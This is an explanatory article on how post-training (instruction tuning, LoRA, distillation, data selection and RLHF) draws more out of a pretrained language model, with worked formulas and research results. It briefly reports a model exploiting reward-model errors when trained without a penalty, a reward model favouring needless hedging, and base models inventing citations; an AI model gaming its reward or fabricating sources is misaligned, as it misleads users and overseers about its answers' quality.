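# Alignment and fine-tuning as ways to get more out of existing training data

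## What does a pretrained model already contain, and why train it further?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, they fit the network to a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, to produce a base model. In post-training, they change how the base model behaves, or how well it performs tasks, by training it on examples of good answers, on judgments of which answer is better, or on answers that a program has checked.

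The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts published in February 2026, found that since January 2025 improvements in AI models had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Before that, most gains came from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. So it matters how much developers can still get out of text they already have, which depends first on what a pretrained model already contains.

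### Predicting the next token

Language models read and predict text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. During pretraining the network takes in a document up to some point and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, its billions of internal numbers, so that this token would have had a higher probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ and a network with weights $\theta$, the quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

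$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. If the next token is "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the sum (using natural logarithms). If the network gave it a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

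A language model cannot predict text very well from grammar alone. To give a high probability to the last line of a calculation or the name of a capital city, it needs something like arithmetic and geography in its weights. Pretraining provides much of this knowledge, but no tendency to use it to help the user.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the base version may produce "(2 points)". Such questions often appear in exam papers, followed by the number of marks rather than the answer, so this continuation has a low loss. The model can still supply the answer if the user rewords the prompt as an unfinished statement, "The capital of France is", because the obvious continuation is then "Paris". People who know such tricks can get useful work out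 of a base model, but CSET points out that needing them makes the model too hard for most people to use.

Likely text can be false. According to CSET, base GPT-3 sometimes produced the claim that frequent knuckle cracking can lead to arthritis, a myth that many people have written down. When asked for sources, a base model may output citations to papers that do not exist, because a plausible citation is likely to come next in the document.

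In work on post-training, "alignment" usually means fitting a model's behaviour to what its users and developers want. (It can also refer more broadly to whether very capable AI systems would pursue aims that are good for people.) In the narrower sense, getting a model to answer "Paris" instead of "(2 points)" counts as alignment, and so does getting it to refuse to give advice on money laundering. When users and developers want different things, developers have more influence because they write the instructions annotators follow when rating answers. CSET adds that current methods make a model unlikely to show harmful abilities in most circumstances but do not remove those abilities. This suggests that such training mainly affects which behaviours the model shows, and has much less effect on what its weights contain.

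### How much text is left

Developers could instead pretrain a bigger model on more text, as they did for years. This is expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The supply of human-written text is also limited.

The best-known estimate of the stock of public human-written text comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is about 240 trillion words, using the paper's rule of thumb of 0.8 English words per token. This "effective" stock excludes text too poor to train on and accounts for the fact that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm.

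If trends continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to reach the size of the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval). The date depends heavily on how developers use their computing power. If they choose the mix of model size and text that gives the best result for a fixed amount of training computation, the stock would suffice for a training run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, a level the researchers expected in 2028. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model takes less computing power to run. With this "overtraining" at a factor of five, the text would run out by 2027, or by 2025 at a factor of a hundred.

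These dates are uncertain, because the estimate behind them has already changed a lot. In 2022 the same group estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that training on the same text several times does little harm raised it by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings increased the estimate by a factor of 10 to 25 in two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the older figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text on the public internet, and describes training sets as close to that limit.

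*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens as the typical range for training sets, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts those of the leading models at tens of trillions. A set of 30 trillion tokens would be a tenth of Epoch's central estimate of the effective stock and nearly a third of its lower bound. The comparison is rough because the effective stock allows for repeated passes, and it is hard to update because several of the largest developers no longer publish the size of their training sets.

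The AI Index reports that leading researchers believe the pool of high-quality human text is already exhausted, a state they call "peak data", and it cites the 2026–2032 window without offering a newer estimate. It found no definitive evidence that synthetic (AI-generated) text can make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the finished models were no better than those trained on human text. More recently, *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result. Models of up to 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, did better when their training text included rewrites of their own pretraining data.

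A developer who collects the newest web pages now gets a great deal of AI-generated content, though estimates of the share vary. The AI Index cites research from Graphite in which AI accounts for over half of the online content published since January 2025. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026), a newspaper feature from September, reports a lower share of one in three new web pages. Developers also increasingly want specialised, expert-level data, according to the OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026).

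Models can keep improving after the supply of new training text runs out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training larger models on a fixed stock of text could still deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in training compute before the gains levelled off. Post-training is another way to improve models without changing the pretraining text.

### What "without new pretraining data" means

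The phrase is narrower than it may sound. It means that the collection of text for next-token prediction stays the same, and that developers begin from a finished base model. Plenty of new information still comes in during post-training:

- prompts, meaning the questions, instructions and tasks to which the model responds during training;
- demonstrations, which pair a prompt with a good response that a person or a more advanced model wrote;
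- comparisons, in which people (or other models) judge which of two or more responses is better;
- checkers, programs that test an answer, for instance by matching a final number against the known solution or by running a piece of code;
- in some cases the outputs of another, usually stronger model, a practice that goes by the name of distillation.

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. CSET notes that nobody could produce enough instruction data to train a language model from scratch, which is why these methods always start from a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who obtained highly capable models by distillation from as few as 1,000 examples. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, which is a lot, the whole set would contain 10 million tokens, a millionth of a pretraining set of 10 trillion.

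Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, complicates the count. The model can generate a very large amount of text in this process; the Safety Report mentions millions of chains of reasoning. But the only data from outside the model are the problems and a judgment of each answer, which may be no more than "right" or "wrong".

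Distillation fits the phrase "getting more out of existing training data" even less well. The teacher model had its own pretraining, perhaps on text that the student was never trained on, so part of the student's gain may come from that extra data. Mid-training, a stage that some developers add between pretraining and later training, is also hard to classify because it can include further next-token prediction on selected text. Any gain that depends on fresh text in this stage is a gain from new data.

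### Present but unreliable

If so little new information is enough, one likely reason is that in many cases the base model can already do the task, but succeeds only occasionally. Pass@1 measures the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k the share it solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Because a language model outputs probabilities, a program can sample different responses to the same prompt, and $k$ can be as large as the budget allows.

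For a single problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is $p = 0.02$, a user who asks once gets a wrong answer 98 times in 100 and would reasonably conclude that the model cannot solve it. The chance of at least one success is 18.3% with ten attempts, $1 - 0.98^{64}$, or 72.6%, with 64, and above 99% with 256. The ability is present but unreliable, which makes it not much use. A user who cannot recognise the right answer cannot pick it out of 64 candidates, and even one who can still has to run 64 attempts. Post-training that raised $p$ to 0.7 would make a single attempt about as likely to succeed as 64 attempts were before.

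Scores on a whole benchmark are harder to interpret because they are averages over problems. Two very different models could both have a pass@1 of 2% on a set of 100 problems. If the first solves every problem in 2% of attempts, its pass@64 is 72.6%. If the second always solves the same two problems and never any other, its pass@64 is still 2%. Further training can reinforce the first model's occasional successes across all 100 problems but may not improve the second at all, and pass@1 doesn't show this difference.

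Researchers estimate pass@k by drawing $n \ge k$ responses to a problem and counting the $c$ correct ones. The usual estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random choice of $k$ of those responses includes at least one correct one. High values can mislead when answers are easy to guess. On a four-option multiple-choice question, random guessing almost always succeeds at least once in 64 attempts, and even with a thousand equally likely answers it does so 6.2% of the time. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) therefore proposes reading a random sample of the base model's correct responses to check whether the reasoning is sound, and reporting how many were false successes.

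These measures make concrete the distinction between elicitation and capability creation, which is central to much of the argument about post-training. Elicitation makes an ability that the base model already has appear reliably. Capability creation gives the model an ability that it could not show before under any feasible prompting or sampling. The definition needs the word "feasible" because, as *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) points out, a language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast number of token sequences. In the strict mathematical sense it can already produce nearly anything, so nothing would count as new. The paper therefore considers what a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training, which means that the boundary between elicitation and creation moves with the budget.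 For example, a solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance of a single success, which one laboratory could run for a few problems and another could not run at all.

Li and Liu conclude that a higher score after training is not evidence of a new ability. Training can raise a benchmark score by making a rare behaviour common, without expanding the range of things the model can do. To claim that training created an ability, researchers have to show that the base model failed even with many attempts. Even then, failing to find a solution in a finite sample doesn't prove that its probability was zero.

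Qu adds that a base model may contain the skills for individual steps as well as complete solutions. It may carry out every step of a problem correctly when given each one separately, yet never combine them. Pass@k on the whole problem then stays near zero, however well the model does on the separate steps, and training that teaches it to combine them does more than make an existing solution more frequent.

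## How does instruction tuning turn a text predictor into an assistant?

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is usually the first step of post-training. A developer collects requests, pairs each with a good response, and trains the base model on the pairs. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but every question in this dataset is followed by an answer, whereas a question on the web may be followed by something else, such as "(2 points)" on an exam.

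### One example from start to finish

Hugging Face, a company whose free software many developers use to train models, gives a small example in its documentation. The request is "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the response is "The sun."

A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, so the training program first has to turn the conversation into a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes how to do this with a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that indicate who is speaking and where a message ends. In the template of Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, a marker opens the user's turn, followed by the question and an end marker. Another marker then opens the assistant's turn, followed by the words "The sun." and an end marker. The choice of markers is arbitrary, and Mistral-7B-Instruct uses different ones even though it comes from the same base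 model as Zephyr-7B. Anyone who runs the model later has to use the same markers as in training, because the wrong ones make it perform far worse. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may even continue the user's message instead of replying.

The program then splits the sequence into tokens and computes the loss. When a dataset lists prompts and responses separately, the tool that Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents counts only the response tokens by default. It gives each prompt token the label −100, which tells the loss function to skip it. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, the loss is

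$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss for each example as the negative log-probability of the whole response given the prompt. The model's predictions still depend on the prompt, but training does not push the model towards writing prompts of its own.

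Suppose the response has four tokens ("The", "sun", the full stop and the end marker) and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05. The loss is then 1.61 + 0.51 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 5.81. About half of it comes from the end marker, since ordinary documents rarely stop after two words. If training raises the four probabilities to 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.22. In this made-up case, the base model already gave the correct answer, "sun", a probability of 0.6, so training mostly taught it to answer briefly and stop.

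Hugging Face also shows the result of running the procedure on a whole dataset, starting from a base model with only 0.6 billion weights. When asked for the capital of France in one word, the tuned model outputs "The capital of France is Paris," which answers the question but ignores the one-word limit.

### Updating all the weights or a small adapter

After computing the loss, the program adjusts the weights to reduce it. In full fine-tuning it updates all of them, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model for every task. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the tuned model uses

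$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is a small number such as 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. It cut memory use only threefold, because the frozen weights still have to be loaded. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ once and for all, so the finished model runs as fast as before.

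LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,070 models trained from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion weights each. Full fine-tuning did better on maths that needs a lot of reasoning, and LoRA did slightly better on open-ended questions. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports a 2025 result from Thinking Machines Lab in which well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the compute. The two methods change the weights differently, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not. Still, if training a small addition works nearly as well as retraining all the weights, instruction tuning probably relies mostly on what is already in them.

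### Why training on some tasks helps with others

An assistant has to handle requests that were not in its training set. The best-known early evidence that instruction tuning helps with this came from FLAN, a Google model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a base model with 137 billion weights and 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that phrased its task as an instruction, such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and held out whole clusters for testing. For example, before testing whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that kind from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, which were similar.

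FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. It beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets even when only GPT-3 had examples. The instruction tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining text.

The model probably learned what the tasks had in common, the convention that an instruction is followed by text that carries it out. It is unlikely to have learned a skill such as inference between sentences from translation exercises. Two other results from Wei and colleagues support this explanation. When they removed the instructions and trained on bare inputs and outputs, performance on held-out tasks was substantially worse, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. FLAN also beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that were already phrased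 as sentences to complete, which a base model can do without learning a new convention.

Held-out scores rose as Wei and colleagues added clusters for more variety, with the exception of sentiment analysis. Google then applied the approach to a model with 540 billion weights in Flan-PaLM (2022), and studied the effects of the number of tasks and the size of the model. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data as 1,836 tasks with 15 million examples. It also reports its own experiments on smaller models of five sizes, tuned on between 8 tasks and the full collection. Scores on held-out tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Scores on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly. One of the tuned models, with 3 billion weights, scored 50.3% on MMLU, an exam-style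 test in 57 subjects, compared with 49.1% for a 175-billion-weight model that Meta had tuned on a different collection.

That result is hard to reconcile with one of FLAN's. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse on held-out tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity. But in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, models of nearly all sizes, including some well below 8 billion weights, kept improving on held-out tasks as training tasks were added, up to the full collection. The base models were of a different type, so the results aren't directly comparable, but small size alone does not seem to prevent improvement. The data also differed. Longpre and colleagues mixed prompts with and without worked examples, added written-out reasoning, and reversed some tasks so that the model had to produce the question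 from the answer. Without the reversed tasks, their 3-billion-weight model's MMLU score dropped from 50.3% to 41.7%.

Newer evidence also points to a shared convention. Harada and colleagues compared their models by the probabilities they assigned to the same test questions, and found that models from the same base became more similar as training went on, whichever dataset they were trained on. Training only on English examples also raised scores on Chinese and Japanese exams. Transfer to harder problems seems to require richer data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) achieved it by combining varied prompts with written-out reasoning.

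### Where the responses come from

The most direct way to get responses is to have people write them. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT, its instruction-following variant of GPT-3, on such demonstrations. Writing them is expensive, and requests that people make up for training tend to be less varied than those of real users.

The model can also write the data itself. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly showed base GPT-3 eight instructions, six from people and two from its own earlier output, and had it write new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for these instructions. A filter discarded any new instruction too similar to an existing one. The process produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples, but in a sample of 200, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and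 output.

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, against 40.8 for the InstructGPT version trained on human demonstrations. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Apart from the 175 tasks and the filtering rules, everything in the training data came from GPT-3, so nearly all of the gain must have come from its own pretraining. But the low starting point exaggerates the improvement. Base GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, and a base model with a sixteenth of its weights scored 25.7. Much of the rise probably reflects learning to answer and then stop, which a model can pick up even from examples with wrong answers. (Other methods build instruction data out of web text.)

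The third source is a stronger model, as in distillation. Stanford researchers built Alpaca (2023) by using Self-Instruct to generate requests and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to answer them, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes. Developers using this approach soon reported that cheap open models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT.

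Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Raters judged about 70% of the outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-weight model's score fell from 17 to 10 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31.

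The raters had largely been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Narrow imitation worked better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions, the 7-billion-weight model scored 22. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has, and that open developers would gain more from better base models. They also warned that training a model to copy answers beyond its knowledge could teach it to make things up.

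Later work on distillation often uses long, written-out solutions instead of chat answers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teacher models solve 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. Results still depended heavily on the base model. When QwQ-32B was the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 27.1% on four maths tests, the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 52.0%, and Qwen-3-14B averaged 77.4%. A student could also score well below its teacher. Qwen-3-4B reached 61.9% after training on solutions from a reasoning model of the same size and family that scored 87.3%.

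Part of any gain from distillation comes from the teacher's training. One way to measure how much the outside responses contribute is to replace them with the student's own. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) came close to this test in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by an already fine-tuned copy of itself, and it averaged 29.4% on coding and maths tests, against 36.8% with the dataset's original solutions. They attribute the lower score to less variety in the self-written solutions. Whatever the cause, the model gained something from the original solutions that it did not get from the self-written ones.

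### Choosing the data

The choice of training examples can matter as much as the number. In experiments with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) found that a good selection method could help as much as doubling the number of examples, or more. According to *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026), some current methods score an example by how difficult it is for the model or by how much the model's answers to it differ. Others look for examples that resemble the target task. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) also selects within each example, choosing which parts of the prompt to keep and which response tokens to count in the loss.

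Older instruction data can make newer models worse. When Harada and colleagues trained recent base models on samples of 1,000 examples, those from FLAN's datasets lowered scores on most benchmarks. The samples covered only part of the original mixture, so this doesn't test FLAN's full recipe. Lower perplexity of the training data under the base model, meaning that the model already predicted the text better, went with larger gains. Perplexity was the best predictor of improvement, better than similarity of topic between the training data and the test.

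Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a method. For each request, they gathered responses from several models, kept those with correct answers, and picked the ones to which the base model gave the highest probability. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7% on the coding and maths tests when trained on these responses, compared with 42.9% when all the responses came from the strongest teacher, a Llama model with 405 billion weights. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, at 41.5% against 38.8%. In a second experiment with general instruction data, training on 350,000 selected examples gave better results than training on the full pool of 1.58 million.

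So a base model does train better on responses close to what it would write itself, but the poor results with self-written solutions suggest this holds only up to a point. Yang and colleagues found the same limit when they compared teachers. The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B. Surprisal is the student's average loss per token on the teacher's solutions before training, so a low value means the text is familiar to the student.

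| Teacher | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio | Student's score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

The best teacher's solutions fell between the most and least familiar. That teacher has 8 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

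Yang and colleagues propose the rank-surprisal ratio for finding this middle ground. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, and the ratio divides the sum of the ranks in a solution by the sum of the surprisals. A token with probability 0.9 in first place has a ratio of 1/0.105, or 9.5, and one with probability 0.001 in fiftieth place has a ratio of 50/6.9, or 7.2. A token with probability 0.1 in second place has a ratio of only 0.87. A low ratio therefore marks steps that the student is unlikely to take but still ranks near the top of its list. Across the five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 (in absolute terms) with performance after training, though all of the tests were in maths.

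The best data for instruction tuning also depends on the training that follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models improved fastest on short examples close to their own output, but that these examples were not the best preparation for reinforcement learning. A developer who picks the model that scores highest after instruction tuning may therefore end up with a weaker one after later training.

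## How does preference learning improve a model's answers?

Instruction tuning needs someone to write a good response to every request, while preference learning only needs someone to judge which of two or more existing responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, most people can tell which of two wedding speeches is funnier, though few could write either.

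Comparisons also contain information that demonstrations lack. A demonstration makes one response more likely but doesn't show which of the model's own habits are bad. Pretraining text includes both expert code and beginners' mistakes, for example, and a coding assistant should recognise the mistakes without making them. A comparison between two of the model's own outputs shows what to do more and what to do less. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, further fine-tuning on only the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement, while methods that also used the rejected summaries did better.

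### From judgments to a score

In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict human judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to build InstructGPT. For the reward model, they took a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 6 billion weights and replaced its last layer, which outputs a probability for each token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

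The usual link between rewards and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For a pair in which the person preferred $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to this choice:

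$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Adding 5 to the reward of every response does not change the loss, so a reward only has meaning in comparison with other rewards for the same prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons quickly by asking each labeller to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they were all shuffled into one dataset. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this.

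In a test with labellers split into five groups, the reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers from the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. This may seem low, but the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. With so much disagreement, even a perfect predictor would be right about an individual labeller's choices only 73% to 84% of the time. (The lower figure applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the upper one if all pairs are equally contested.)

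### Reward minus a penalty for moving away

Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Maximising the reward alone works badly, because the reward model is only an estimate, and it is most accurate for responses similar to those that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model trained this way can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the instruction-tuned one:

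$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training averages this quantity over many prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \big(p(y \mid x) / p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from the model in training, and it is zero when the two models are identical. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs usually add the reward at the end of the response and subtract the penalty at each token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty for producing it is $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$.

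For a single prompt, the best trade-off has an exact solution. Leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective is a sum over all possible responses, and the two terms combine into one:

$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution $p^*$, and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta \, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $p = p^*$, so the optimum is

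$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows their probabilities before training and at the optimum for three values of $\beta$.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
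|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Poor | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

For $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are $e^4 = 54.6$, $e^2 = 7.39$ and 1. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives 1.09, 1.33 and 0.80. Dividing each by their total, 3.22, gives the new probabilities. The excellent answer goes from one response in fifty to one in three, and the average reward rises from 0.22 to 1.09. The acceptable answer is now the most common, ahead of the excellent one because it started out nine times as likely. A model that always gave the excellent answer would have a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be $\log 50$, or 3.91. Subtracting $\beta$ times this divergence from the reward leaves 0.04, which is worse than the 0.22 of the model before training.

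An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. A tiny starting probability is nearly as limiting. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that starts at one in a trillion needs a reward about 13.8 points above all the others to make up half of the responses. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that means people would reject it only about once in a million comparisons. So in the ideal case, preference learning is elicitation, because it only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

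### Why real training departs from the formula

No program can add up rewards over all possible responses, so developers work with samples. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each change to the model. They sampled 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of appearing among eight samples. Under the formula, such a response would receive its full reward if it were excellent, but in training it would probably never be sampled.

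Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02. At the optimum for that value, a reward lead of 1 should multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the model would almost always give the top-scoring answer to each prompt. Their model almost certainly stayed far from this. The penalty still mattered, as labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty ($\beta = 0$) or a large one ($\beta = 2$), and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

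The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of many others. These side effects can be useful. For example, InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data was about 96% English and contained little code. But *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model Amazon researchers trained with RLHF on unfiltered public prompts became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. Because of these side effects, the proof that the optimum only reweights existing answers doesn't fully apply to a trained network.

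Errors in the reward model grow as well. With $\beta = 0.5$, overrating an answer by 1 point makes it 7.4 times as likely as it should be relative to the others. Some errors come from the judgments used to train the reward model. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because their instructions encouraged labellers to reward humility.

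### The InstructGPT experiment

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models to summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, extended it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to the company's models. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, which covered spotting sensitive content and agreement with the researchers' own rankings. Then they trained GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights in three stages:

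1. Labellers wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had made up themselves, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
2. Labellers ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, and the team trained the reward model on the rankings.
3. The team trained the fine-tuned model with PPO to score well on the reward model, using about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels.

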